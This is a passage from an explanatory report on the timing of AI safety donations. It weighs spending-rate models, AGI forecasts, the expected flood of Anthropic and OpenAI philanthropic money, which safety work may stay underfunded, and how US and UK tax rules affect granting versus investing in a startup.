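M is the money, x the yearly spending and R the stock of safety research. The exponent η measures something different from the η in the previous formula. U is the overall chance of success, which is the chance p that AGI arrives on a given date multiplied by the chance S that it goes well with the research available then, added up over all possible dates. S follows an S-shaped curve, so the first research hardly helps, later research helps a lot, and beyond some point more adds little.

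A late burst of spending is inefficient because of the exponent η. Cook guesses that η is 0.3 for research, so spending ten times as much in one year would produce only twice as much research (10^0.3 ≈ 2.0). Spreading the same money evenly over ten years would produce five times as much research as spending it all in one year.

The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money each year, were roughly:

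| Median arrival of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% to 6.5% |

The field was spending at most 3%. If safety is hard and AGI is far away, the funder does best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve, but if AGI is near, it has no time to save.

Spending at the wrong speed did less harm than these differences suggest. In most cases, the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than the simple policy of spending each year's investment growth, and choosing better projects could easily gain as much.

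The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The model leaves out most safety research by people the funder doesn't pay, and it assumes that spending can't delay AGI. It also assumes that funders never run out of projects and that the projects get worse only gradually, but real funders may run out of projects worth funding. Trammell reviewed the model and thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole field's budget, but he found mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

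A donor with $1 million controls a tiny part of the field's budget, so a best spending rate of 12% for the field doesn't mean she should give away 12% of her money this year. To move the field toward that rate, she should give everything now if it is spending too slowly and save everything if it is spending too fast. Her best choice therefore depends on what other donors do, and they may respond to her, which is why Trammell treats the problem as a game between funders.

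### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022, about two weeks before FTX collapsed. They had counted Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion as more than half of the wealth behind effective altruism, the movement that supplied most AI safety money. Several other inputs have changed since then:

| Input | In 2022 | In late 2026 | Effect on the best spending rate now |
|---|---|---|---|
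| Metaculus median for general AI | 2040 | November 2030 | Higher |
| Money committed to AI safety | About $4 billion | $40 billion to $100 billion, on informal guesses | Higher |
| Growth of that money | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% | Much faster so far for holders of Anthropic shares | Higher, if it continues |
| Help from AI in doing safety research | Mostly left out | Growing | Lower, because later money may buy more |

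The first change matters most. In the medium-difficulty column, moving the median from 2040 to 2030 raises the best rate from 12% to 30%. That understates the change, because 2030 was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote and is now four years away.

More money also raises the best spending rate, since a rich funder can reach the steep part of the curve without saving first. Manifund estimates that AI safety giving will total $1.85 billion in 2026, or about 2% to 5% of the money that may eventually be available. The field is therefore spending many times as much as in 2022, but not clearly a larger share of its money. Much of that money is in Anthropic shares that the owners can't sell yet, so they couldn't spend 30% this year. A donor who already has cash could do some of the early spending that these owners can't.

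### Work that has to start early

The models treat a dollar of research as about equally useful whenever it is spent, but some work takes years however much money is available. New researchers need training and then experience. Each step in basic research depends on the last. An institution needs time to hire people and earn the trust of governments before anyone will act on its advice.

Cotton-Barratt summarises an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that efforts to grow a field and set its direction should generally come before direct work on the problem. Dickens tried a version of the model that uses labour instead of money. In that version, if the field has 1% of the labour it needs, can increase that labour by 20% a year, and AGI is expected around 2050, everyone should work on expanding the field until 2050.

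That conclusion reverses if AGI arrives soon. At 20% a year, the workforce grows about 80-fold in 24 years but only doubles in four. A donor who expects AGI around 2030 should therefore fund researchers who can already do useful work rather than programmes that recruit students. Cotton-Barratt similarly suggests that early arrival favours direct research, even if researchers have to guess what kind of AI they will face and solve the problem only for that kind.

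The choice also depends on how long the results last. Cook guessed that influence fades by about 25% a year, because some developers lose their lead and new ones appear, while research fades by about 3%. After eight years, about 14% of the influence and 79% of the research would remain. That favours doing research early and buying influence closer to the important decisions. But Cook also expected competition from other groups to raise the price of influence, eventually to 50 times its 2015 level, so a donor who waits for the ideal moment to fund policy work may be unable to afford it.

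Money invested in a startup can't fund other safety work until the exit, although the startup can do some early work itself. If it trains people who later do safety research elsewhere, or produces basic research that others use, that counts towards the investment's direct effect. A startup that only sells filters for chatbots probably does little of either.

### Buying computing power late

The strongest case for saving is that money may buy much more safety research once AI can do the research. During an intelligence explosion, donors could buy computing power to run many AIs as safety researchers, pay for experiments and training runs, and perhaps keep other AI systems under control. MacAskill and Davidson's advice to save most philanthropic money for that period depends on this possibility.

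One proponent of the plan thinks it could spend tens of billions of dollars in today's money and still use the last dollar well. The proponent roughly estimates that giving another $1 billion to good AI safety nonprofits today would lower the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.04 points for saving it to buy computing power later, or perhaps 0.1 with better investments. Those figures already include investment growth, and the proponent calls them very unstable.

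Even the proponent of saving expects a good grant today to do about 1.5 to 4 times as much as the same money saved to buy computing power later. The reason to save is that today's nonprofits can't use all the money that very rich donors have. That doesn't apply to a donor with $1 million, who can give all of it to good organisations this year.

The donor also may not be able to buy the computing power when the time comes. The leading AI companies might keep it for their own research, or governments might take control of it. Its price could rise steeply once an hour of computing can replace an hour of an expert's work. If the donor's money grows tenfold but the price rises 20-fold, she can buy only half as much computing power as she could have at the start, although better AI may do much more with it.

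Safety researchers would also need access to the best models, which AI companies might not sell to outsiders. Somebody would have to decide what the AI researchers should work on and check that their results were honest and correct. Few people have worked on these problems, so a grant to plan how donors would buy and use the computing power could be a good use of money today. It would also make other donors' savings more valuable.

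Cook and Corlouer also tested the effect of a "fire alarm", a warning to funders that AGI is about to arrive. The value of a funder's plan rose by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of its money in the last six months before AGI, and by 56% if it could spend 20% in the last year. These two figures are unreliable because Trammell found that the model wrongly made the relative value of spending after the alarm depend on the units used for money. The error shouldn't affect the main results, which don't include an alarm.

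Even if late spending is as valuable as its supporters hope, it favors holding an index fund or listed shares over a safety startup, because the donor would need cash within months of the warning. If the explosion begins in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a startup she backs now will almost certainly still be private. She could try to sell her shares to another investor, but buyers might offer little for a small company's shares if AI looked likely to replace its product.

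### Does money keep any use afterwards?

The calculations so far have given money no value after the deadline. If AI goes well, a donor could still spend it on other things she cares about, which is why Dickens's model gives leftover money some value. But the economy might change so much that savings from before AGI hardly matter, or a new government might not respect old property rights. Some people hope that money could buy a say in how humanity uses the resources of space. The proponent of buying computing power also includes this possibility in the estimates, but thinks it unlikely.

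Investing looks modestly better if money that arrives after the deadline keeps a little of its value. Suppose there is a 15% yearly risk of reaching the deadline, and a dollar that arrives too late is still worth 10% of one granted today. A dollar returned after eight years is then worth 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.35 of a dollar granted today, instead of 0.27. If the donor triples her money and gives away 80%, each dollar she invested is worth 0.83 instead of 0.65, which is still less than a grant. The 0.65 figure applies if she cares only about safety.

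Safety money may also stay useful after the forecast AGI milestone. The first AGI might be controllable while its successors are not, or governments might halt development before anything irreversible happens. If money stays useful for five years after the milestone, an investment that takes eight years to exit returns the money in time as long as the milestone arrives after 2029. On the Metaculus forecast, the chance of exiting in time is then a little over 50%, compared with 34% if money becomes useless the day AGI arrives.

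## Will money returned later still be scarce?

Money returned later will probably not be scarce for most AI safety work. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised charity more than 25 times as much as the whole field has spent so far, and they can start moving some of it in spring 2027. A donor whose startup investment pays out in eight years will give alongside them, so each of her dollars may achieve much less than it would today. But some kinds of work will probably get almost none of the new money.

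### Why other people's money matters

Grantmakers try to fund the best projects first, so each extra dollar goes to a slightly worse one. A simple way to model this is to assume that each doubling of the field's yearly funding adds the same amount of good. An extra dollar then does half as much good if yearly funding doubles, and a tenth as much if it grows tenfold.

The supply of good projects can grow too. If it doubles along with the funding, each project gets as much as before, and an extra dollar is as useful as ever. On this model,

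v = growth in good projects ÷ growth in funding

where both are multiples over the years the donor waits. Suppose funding grows by 60% a year for eight years and good projects by 40%. Then v is (1.4 ÷ 1.6)^8, or 0.34, which is close to the 0.3 in the earlier examples. If good projects grow by only 20% a year, v is 0.10, and a 3x return of which she gives away 80% is worth only 0.24 of a grant today. If projects keep up with funding, v is 1 and the same return is worth 2.4. All of this leaves out the chance that transformative AI arrives before the money does.

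### The money tied to Anthropic

Anthropic's charitable money comes from the company, its staff and its founders. The table values this money at the listing price of $83 a share, using figures that Canelakes collected from the company's filing, TechCrunch and the Associated Press.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Earliest release | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable | Anthropic still owns the fund and decides what it pays for |
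| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Spring 2027 for most shares | TechCrunch estimated the amount; the money may sit in donor-advised funds |
| Company match on staff pledges | $46 billion | When staff give their shares | Depends on what staff give |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Partly around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Not legally binding; no dates, amounts or recipients |

These add up to about $248 billion, or a sixth of the company. Before the listing, Anthropic gave a slightly higher figure of roughly 20% of its shares, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

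The Public Benefit Fund could become much larger. Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to the fund and lets its board add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). TechCrunch reported that the rise is measured from the listing price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. The fund's existing shares would then be worth $105 billion, and the extra 2% would add about $45 billion.

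About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees give, and one for each share that newer employees give. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of 2.3 shares, so about two thirds of the pledged shares probably qualify for the higher rate.

The founders' pledges are the least certain, because Anthropic's filing calls them voluntary and revocable. A founder who changes their mind breaks no contract.

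### OpenAI's foundation and Coefficient Giving

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025. That makes it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140 billion of the total was equity in OpenAI, and most of the rest was rights to more shares.

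The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of its assets at the end of that year. That percentage somewhat understates its generosity, because it started the year with only $14 million on hand. In the eight months to December 2026, it approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It has also promised $25 billion in total, but without a deadline.

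Coefficient Giving plans to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, most of it to AI safety. That is far less than these figures, but the money is for this year. The field will depend mainly on Coefficient's grants while the owners of the larger fortunes wait for lock-ups to end and decide what to do with their money.

### How much of it is for AI safety?

Very little of the Public Benefit Fund may reach independent safety work. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company because the results also have commercial value. The fund's suggested uses are large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to groups such as workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic's other promises so far look similar: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to place early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area.

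The OpenAI Foundation's three initial programmes include one for "AI resilience", which includes reducing the technology's risks, and one for curing diseases. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that help people get services, run arts organisations or report local news. Manifund expects about $250 million of the foundation's 2026 grants to go to AI safety, roughly a quarter of the $1 billion the foundation has approved. If the foundation spends the $25 billion it has promised evenly over ten years and the proportion stays the same, AI safety will get about $625 million a year.

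The founders and staff are harder to predict. In one informal estimate from 2026, good AI safety work would eventually receive 17% of the founders' shares, 14% of the staff's and 3.5% of the outside investors'. Weighted by each group's stake in Anthropic, this comes to about 7% of the company, or $105 billion at the listing price.

That is probably too high, because the estimate was based on staff having pledged about 16% of the company. By TechCrunch's figures, the pledges and the match together come to about 4.4%. If about a fifth of that goes to AI safety, as the estimate implies, the total falls to 5% of Anthropic, or about $75 billion. That is still around 40 times what Manifund expects all funders to give to AI safety in 2026.

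### The case for giving before the others

*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025) argues for giving sooner because of this money. Kaufman usually gives away half his income, and in December 2025 he was considering giving from his savings too.

He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or give half each year. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's budget this year, but only 1% next year. If the percentage is what counts, that $100,000 would have to grow about ninefold in a year to justify holding it back.

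Running a growing project also made Kaufman think that organisations would soon be short of capacity rather than money. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began funding it.

When he wrote, people were talking about a $300 billion valuation for Anthropic, and a prediction market's median listing date was June 2027. Anthropic listed seven months earlier, at five times that valuation. The wave of money he wanted to get ahead of is therefore larger and closer than he expected.

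Pollard of the Associated Press cites a rough calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, equal to 6% of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. If a fifth of that new money went to AI safety, the field's yearly funding would grow fivefold, from about $1.85 billion to $9.25 billion. If there were no more good projects than today, v, the value of a later safety dollar relative to one granted now, would be 0.2. A dollar invested at a 3x return would then be worth as much as $0.48 granted now, if the donor gave away 80% of the return. With twice as many good projects, it would be worth $0.96.

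Most of that fall would come in the first two or three years, as the new donors start giving. Funding might grow more slowly afterwards, and waiting would then matter less. So Kaufman's argument is a strong reason to give in 2026 or early 2027, but a much weaker reason to hurry for somebody who receives money in 2030.

### Small gifts that steer large ones

An early donor can also affect what later donors fund. Large funders are better at expanding existing organisations than at starting new ones, and a new funder with few staff will probably begin by picking from a list of known organisations.

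Suppose a $100,000 grant has a 10% chance of creating an organisation that later gets $20 million from big donors. If the organisation is 10% better than what those donors would otherwise have funded, the early grant adds an expected $200,000 worth of later giving. If v is 0.2, that does as much good as $40,000 of grants today, in addition to what the organisation achieves with the first $100,000.

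If the big donors would instead have left the $20 million unspent because they had nowhere to put it, the early donor can take credit for the whole sum. The expected value is then $2 million of later giving, which is worth $400,000 of grants today, or four times the original gift. So although a glut of money makes later giving less valuable, it can make starting something now more valuable.

The 10% chance is the weak point. Most new organisations don't become favourites of large funders, and a donor who backs projects because she expects other funders to like them may end up guessing what will be fashionable.

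### Will the money really arrive?

Kaufman said he might be wrong because Anthropic could fail, its staff might have to wait years to sell their shares, or they might want to fund other things. The listing has made the first two less likely, but there are other reasons to expect less money for AI safety than the headline figures suggest.

**Donors may not keep their pledges.** The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects donors with AI wealth to feel more urgency. David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. He still expects Anthropic's people to follow through eventually. That may be too late for a donor worried about the next five years.

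Shares that employees put into donor-advised funds must eventually go to charity, but there is no deadline. If all $66 billion of staff pledges and matching shares went into these funds and the holders granted 5% a year, charities would get $3.3 billion a year. If a fifth of that went to AI safety, the field's funding would rise by about 36% from its 2026 level. With no new projects, v would then be about 0.74, far above the 0.2 that followed from Ransohoff's figure. How quickly holders grant the money may therefore matter as much as how much they put in.

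Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Some employees of the big AI labs already get up to 20 cold emails a week from charities and wealth managers, and few have time to compare proposals. Existing charities with plenty of money can find it hard to spend well too. The Future of Life Institute reportedly held several hundred million dollars but paid out only about $30 million in 2025.

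The organisations that receive the money have to hire people. At an assumed cost of $300,000 per worker, $1.85 billion pays for about 6,000 people a year, and $9.25 billion for about 31,000. Somebody has to train and manage the extra 25,000. An organisation that grows from ten people to a hundred also needs managers, accountants and a way for its founders to judge whether the work is good. AI agents could do a growing part of the research, which would let organisations use the money with fewer new staff, but people still have to set the agents' tasks and check the results.

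If donors break or delay their pledges, less money reaches the field, so money returned later will still be scarce. If organisations can't grow, money goes unspent and an extra dollar achieves little. In either case the new wealth may not solve the field's problems, but only broken or delayed pledges favour a donor who waits.

### How much can safety nonprofits use?

According to an informal estimate from mid-2026, funders would have to set aside about $7 billion today to fund AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If this is right, the nonprofits need only a small part of the $40 billion to $100 billion that may eventually be available.

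The estimate starts from spending of $1.5 billion a year, which grows to 1.6 times as much each year. The money set aside doubles each year. A bill that arrives after t years therefore costs 0.8^t as much in today's money, because 1.6 ÷ 2 is 0.8. With spending spread evenly through each year, the total is

1.5 × ∫ 0.8^t dt = 1.5 ÷ ln(1.25) ≈ $6.7 billion

where t runs from zero to infinity. The total is finite only because investments grow faster than spending. With ordinary returns the bills grow faster than the money, so the total depends on how long they continue:

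| Yearly investment growth | 4 years to superintelligence | 8 years | 12 years | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the estimate) | $4.0B | $5.6B | $6.3B | $6.7B |
| 60% | $6.0B | $12B | $18B | No limit |
| 17.2% (Nasdaq, last ten years) | $12B | $53B | $197B | No limit |
| 7% (index fund) | $15B | $89B | $462B | No limit |

If superintelligence arrives in four years, the nonprofits would need a modest amount of money at any of these rates. If it arrives in eight years and the return is 7%, they would use nearly all the available money, even by the highest guess of how much there is.

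Anthropic's shares have recently risen in value by much more than 100% a year, but they can't do so for long. Eight more doublings would raise the company's value from $1.5 trillion to $384 trillion, which is most of the world's wealth today. Some investors expect AI to make the world rich enough for that, but a funder who plans on it will run out of money if those investors are wrong.

The spending side of the estimate is no more certain. The 1.6 comes from how fast donors have recently increased their giving, and nobody has measured how much nonprofits could use well. After eight years at that rate, nonprofits would be spending $64 billion a year, which is hard to imagine in a field that now struggles to find managers. If their spending grew by 30% a year instead, eight years of it would cost $29 billion at a 7% return. The estimate also leaves out the computing power that donors may want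 to buy during an intelligence explosion.

So established nonprofits probably won't be short of money if AI arrives soon or AI shares keep rising fast, but they could be if AI takes longer and markets return to normal. Even the proponent of the $7 billion figure thinks the field is spending too little now.

### Work that will probably stay short of money

New donors will mostly fund work that fits their own opinions and interests. Transformer expects groups that do alignment research, test models or write practical policy to benefit most, because much of that work fits Anthropic's view of what safety requires. It expects little of the money to reach groups such as MIRI or PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

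Campaigns to stop or slow AI are the clearest case of work likely to still be short of money later. Most of the new donors hold shares that such a campaign would make less valuable, and many of them believe that building advanced AI carefully is better than leaving it to others. Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, but supporting that option is very different from funding campaigns for a pause. However, Tallinn, who favours a moratorium, could fund these groups generously if he chose to.

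Money for **lobbying** may also stay scarce. US law lets ordinary charities lobby only a limited amount, while "501(c)(4)" groups can lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Anthropic matches staff gifts only to ordinary charities, so a longer-serving employee with $1,000 of shares can send $4,000 to a research charity or $1,000 to a lobbying group. The Public Benefit Fund's shares can't pay for lobbying or politics. But Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, so money will probably be scarcest for groups that want rules Anthropic opposes. US law also limits each person to giving about $7,000 per candidate in an election cycle, so direct gifts to candidates depend more on the number of donors than on their wealth.

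**Watchdogs that refuse money from the labs** can't use much of the new wealth. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions, and says it has turned down other gifts to protect its independence. Epoch AI, by contrast, accepts money from AI labs. METR is well known enough in the field to find other donors, but a new watchdog with the same rules may find it much harder, and few billion-dollar funders have no ties to any AI company.

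**Small, untested projects** have a different problem: large funders lack the time to look at them. A grantmaker who has to give away $500 million a year can't spend a week on a $50,000 request. Giving large funders more money makes this worse unless they also hire more people or hand part of their budgets to others.

A donor who wants to support one of these four kinds of work has a better case for investing first, because v could stay close to 1. If the startup she invests in returns 3x and she gives away 80%, the returned money is worth up to 2.4 times a grant today. But on the Metaculus forecast, an exit after eight years has only a 34% chance of coming before general AI, which lowers the 2.4 to about 0.8. She also has to stay independent. If OpenAI or Anthropic buys the startup with its own shares, she will have the same conflict of interest as the donors whose money the watchdogs turn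 away.

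## How does tax change the choice for an individual donor?

An American donor in the top tax bracket who grants $1 million in 2026 can recover about $347,000 of it through her tax return. If she buys startup shares instead, she recovers nothing that year, but she can usually claim the deduction later, when she gives the proceeds away, and by then it will have grown along with the money. Tax changes the choice more if the startup fails, if it succeeds on a very large scale, or if its direct effect on AI safety is a big part of the reason to invest.

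The American examples in this section follow a single donor with a salary of $2 million a year and no other deductions. They exclude state taxes unless otherwise noted.

### What a grant costs after tax

Americans who itemise their deductions can subtract gifts to charities from their taxable income. *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*, a donor guide from the IRS, the US tax authority, rules out deductions for gifts to individuals, lobbying groups, most foreign organisations and groups run for profit. A donor therefore can't deduct a gift to a for-profit safety company. If she wants to support one, she should normally ask for shares, because a gift would give her neither a deduction nor a stake.

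A donor can deduct cash gifts to public charities up to 60% of her adjusted gross income, which is roughly her total income before most deductions. If her adjusted gross income is $2 million, she can deduct up to $1.2 million a year and carry any excess forward for five years. A donor who earns $500,000 a year and gives $1 million would deduct $300,000 in each of the first three years and the remaining $100,000 in the fourth.

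Congress made deductions slightly less generous in 2025. *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues, 2025), a summary for members of Congress, describes two changes that took effect in 2026. Itemisers can now deduct only the part of their gifts above 0.5% of their income, and people in the top bracket lose 2/37 of their itemised deductions. The 0.5% floor removes $10,000 from our donor's $1 million, and the 2/37 cut removes another $53,514. Deducting the remaining $936,486 at the top rate of 37% saves her $346,500.

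Each dollar above the floor therefore saves her 35 cents. *OBBBA Updates to Charitable Deduction Changes How Donors Think*, from New York's society of accountants (NYSSCPA), gives the same figure and reports that donors are already rethinking the timing and size of their gifts. The floor slightly favours one large gift over many small ones. Eight yearly grants of $125,000 would lose her $80,000 of deductions, worth $28,000 in tax savings, while a single grant of $1 million would lose her $10,000 of deductions, worth $3,500.

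### Tax on a successful investment

The donor can't deduct the price of startup shares when she buys them. If she later sells them for $3 million, her profit is $2 million. The top federal rate on gains from assets held for more than a year remains 20% in 2026, according to NTD's *IRS Announces 2026 Tax Bracket Updates, Inflation-Based Adjustments*. The IRS's *Capital Gains and Losses* explains that people with high incomes may also owe the 3.8% net investment income tax on their gains. Together, the two taxes come to $476,000, or 16% of the proceeds. On the earlier assumptions, this lowers the value of the returned money from 0.72 to 0.61.

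But many startup investors pay much less than that, because section 1202 of the tax code exempts some or all of the gain on "qualified small business stock". San José State University's *§1202 Partial exclusion for gain from certain small business stock* marks up the statute with the 2025 changes. For shares acquired after 4 July 2025, investors can exempt part of the gain after holding for three years and all of it after five. Investors who bought earlier have to hold for more than five years to get any exemption.

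The IRS's *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses* gives a maximum rate of 28% for the part of a section 1202 gain that remains taxable. With the 3.8% tax added, a sale for $3 million works out like this:

| Shares held for | Share of the gain exempt | Tax on a $2 million gain | Left to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 years | 0% | $476,000 | $2.52M |
| 3 years | 50% | $318,000 | $2.68M |
| 4 years | 75% | $159,000 | $2.84M |
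| 5 years or more | 100% | $0 | $3.00M |

The earlier examples assumed no tax on a 3x return after eight years, which is right for a qualifying startup. Some startups are bought sooner, as several AI security companies were. In that case, section 1045 of the US tax code lets a donor who has held her shares for more than six months postpone the tax by buying other qualifying shares within 60 days of the sale. This helps if she wants to reinvest in a second startup, but not if she wants to make grants.

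A safety startup qualifies only if it is an American company that pays corporate tax and has assets of no more than $75 million just after it issues the shares. The investor must buy the shares from the company, either directly or through a venture fund. The exemption also excludes insurance, consulting, engineering services and any business whose main asset is the skill or reputation of its staff. A firm that sells monitoring software should qualify, but a firm that insures AI agents or a small auditing firm that mostly sells its experts' time might not. Shares also don't qualify if the company buys back more than 5% of its stock, by value, between one year before and one year after it issues them.

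The exemption also has a cap for each company, which is the greater of $15 million of gain or ten times what the investor paid for the shares she sells. Cilluffo and colleagues report that Congress removed the ten-times alternative, but the amended statute still contains it. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Partial exclusion for gain from certain small business stock* also records a change to the dollar limit but not to the alternative. The cap would affect our donor only if her $1 million returned more than 16x. At 30x, she would pay $3.3 million in tax on the $14 million of gain above the cap.

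Shares from Anthropic's Series A almost certainly didn't qualify for the federal tax exclusion for small business stock, because the round raised $124 million when the limit on a company's assets was $50 million. An American who put $1 million into that round and sold at the listing price would receive $324 million and owe about $77 million of it in federal tax.

Some states also tax the gain. California, where many people with AI fortunes live, doesn't recognise the federal exemption and has a top rate of 13.3%, so a Californian could owe $266,000 in state tax on a $2 million gain that is free of federal tax.

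### Giving the shares instead of selling them

The donor can avoid tax on the gain by giving the shares to a public charity, which can sell them without paying capital gains tax. If she has held them for more than a year, the IRS lets her deduct their full market value, including the untaxed gain. If she has held them for a year or less, she can generally deduct only what she paid for them.

But the deduction limit is lower for gifts of appreciated shares, at 30% of her income, or $600,000 a year, though she can still carry any excess forward for up to five years. Unlisted shares worth more than $5,000 also need a formal appraisal. And she has to give the shares before a sale is practically certain, or the IRS may tax her on the gain as if she had sold them herself.

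So if section 1202 already exempts the whole gain, she may as well sell the shares and give cash, because she can then use up her deduction faster. Giving the shares is better when the company doesn't qualify, when the gain is far above the cap, or when she lives in a state that would tax it. The same applies to an index fund, which gets no exemption but is easy to give. Section 1202 is therefore a weak reason to prefer a startup to a fund if she plans to give everything away. (Different rules apply if she gives through a foundation or a donor-advised fund.)

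### When the startup fails

A donor can deduct a grant even if it achieves nothing, while a failed investment may save her very little tax. She can set a capital loss against any amount of capital gains, but the IRS lets her deduct only $3,000 a year of any remaining loss from her other income. If she has no gains, a $1 million loss saves her $1,110 a year and would take 333 years to use up. If she has $1 million of gains from selling other shares, it saves her $238,000.

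Section 1244 is more generous to investors in very small companies. GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code* lets an individual treat up to $50,000 of losses a year as ordinary losses, or $100,000 for a married couple filing jointly. At the top rate, a $50,000 loss saves $18,500 in tax. But the company must not have raised more than $1 million from selling shares, including the shares in question. A $3 million seed round exceeds that limit, so section 1244 mostly helps people who make the first small investments.

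If a donor's shares have lost most but not all of their value, she is better off selling them and giving the cash. Suppose she paid $1 million for shares that are now worth $200,000. If she gives the shares, she can deduct $200,000 but cannot use the $800,000 loss. Selling first gets her the same deduction and lets her set the loss against future gains.

### Four ways to use $1 million

The table compares four paths for the donor's $1 million. In the two where her investment succeeds, the startup qualifies under section 1202 and returns 3x after eight years, and she gives everything away.

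| Path | Charities receive | Income tax the donor saves | When she saves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the money now | $1 million | $346,500 | This year |
| Invest, sell and give the cash | $3 million | About $1.04 million | Over three years after the exit |
| Invest and give the shares | $3 million | About $1.04 million | Over five years after the gift |
| Invest and lose everything | Nothing | $238,000 with enough other gains, otherwise $1,110 a year | After the loss |

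If the startup doesn't qualify, selling the shares and donating the cash gives charity $2.52 million and saves the donor at most about $880,000 in tax. The result of donating the shares directly doesn't change.

If a donor invests $1 million, gets a 3x return and gives away the $3 million, the deduction saves her slightly more than $1 million in tax. She could keep those savings and end up richer than when she began. If she wants all the money to go to AI safety, she has to give away the tax savings as well.

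### Why the deduction is delayed and not lost

Suppose the deduction returns a share *a* of every gift, and the donor gives away each refund too. A gift of $1 produces a refund of a, which she gives away for a further refund of a², and so on. Each dollar of her own money therefore pays for

1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a)

dollars of grants. With a = 0.35, her $1 million pays for about $1.54 million of grants, if she can use every deduction and the floor is small enough to ignore.

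Now suppose she invests the dollar and it returns M, with no tax on the gain. She gives away the proceeds and every refund, at a time when the deduction returns a share *b* of each gift. That pays for M/(1 − b) dollars of grants. The ratio between the two routes is

[M/(1 − b)] ÷ [1/(1 − a)] = M × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

If the deduction is worth the same at both dates, b equals a and the ratio is M. Her $1 million pays for $1.54 million of grants now or $4.62 million after a 3x return, still three times as much. The 35% deduction doesn't favor granting now, because she also gets it if she grants later.

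There is one real head start, though. The donor's $1 million pays for $1.54 million of grants but only $1 million of shares, so the deduction magnifies the good she does by granting and not the good the startup does with her investment. If q is the worth of the returned money, as before, investing wins only if

(1 − a) × d + q > 1

In the main example, where q is 0.72, tax raises the threshold that the direct effect d has to exceed from 0.28 to 0.43. In an earlier example, a 2x startup did 60% as much good directly as a grant, for a total of 1.08. For a top-rate American who gives away her refunds, the total is 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.48 = 0.87, so the grant does more good.

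A donor who funds lobbying groups can ignore this adjustment, since she gets no deduction on either route.

### What does change the ratio

Tax on the gain reduces the donor's return multiple, M. If she pays tax at rate c on the profit, M becomes M − c(M − 1), so at 23.8% a 3x return falls to 2.52x. She can usually avoid this tax by donating the shares instead of selling them first.

A change in her tax rate can raise or lower the ratio. If she has retired by the time of the exit and the deduction returns only 24% of her gifts, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.57 (3 × 0.65/0.76). If she has no taxable income left, it falls to 1.95. If Congress raises taxes and the deduction returns 45%, it rises to 3.55. Because of the 2025 law, a top-rate donor who bought shares in 2018, when the deduction was worth 37%, and gave the proceeds away in 2026 got about 3% less from waiting than she could have expected.

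The income limits matter most for the few big winners that supply most of the average return. If the earlier startup with a 10% chance of returning 30x succeeds, our donor gives away $24 million of shares and keeps the rest. She still earns $2 million a year, so she can deduct at most $600,000 a year for six years, a total of $3.6 million. That saves her $1.26 million in tax, compared with $8.4 million if she could deduct the whole gift.

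With the other assumptions unchanged, the returned money is now worth 0.49 instead of 0.72, and d has to exceed 0.78. She could use more of the deduction by spreading her gifts over ten or fifteen years, but then the money would arrive even later. The limits matter less to a donor whose income is large compared with her likely gains.

Tax relief on losses favors investing. In the same example, the startup fails 90% of the time, so a donor with plenty of other gains saves $214,000 in tax on average. If she gives that away too, it adds about 0.06 to the worth of the returned money. Many wealthy donors will get almost nothing from this relief because they won't have other taxable gains, which they can avoid by giving away their best-performing shares.

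### British donors

In Britain, tax relief favours startup shares much more. Under Gift Aid, the tax relief for charitable gifts, a charity that receives £1 million from a donor reclaims £250,000 from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority. A donor who pays income tax at 45% on enough of her income can also reclaim £312,500. The charity then has £1.25 million, and the gift has cost her £687,500, or 55p for each pound the charity receives.

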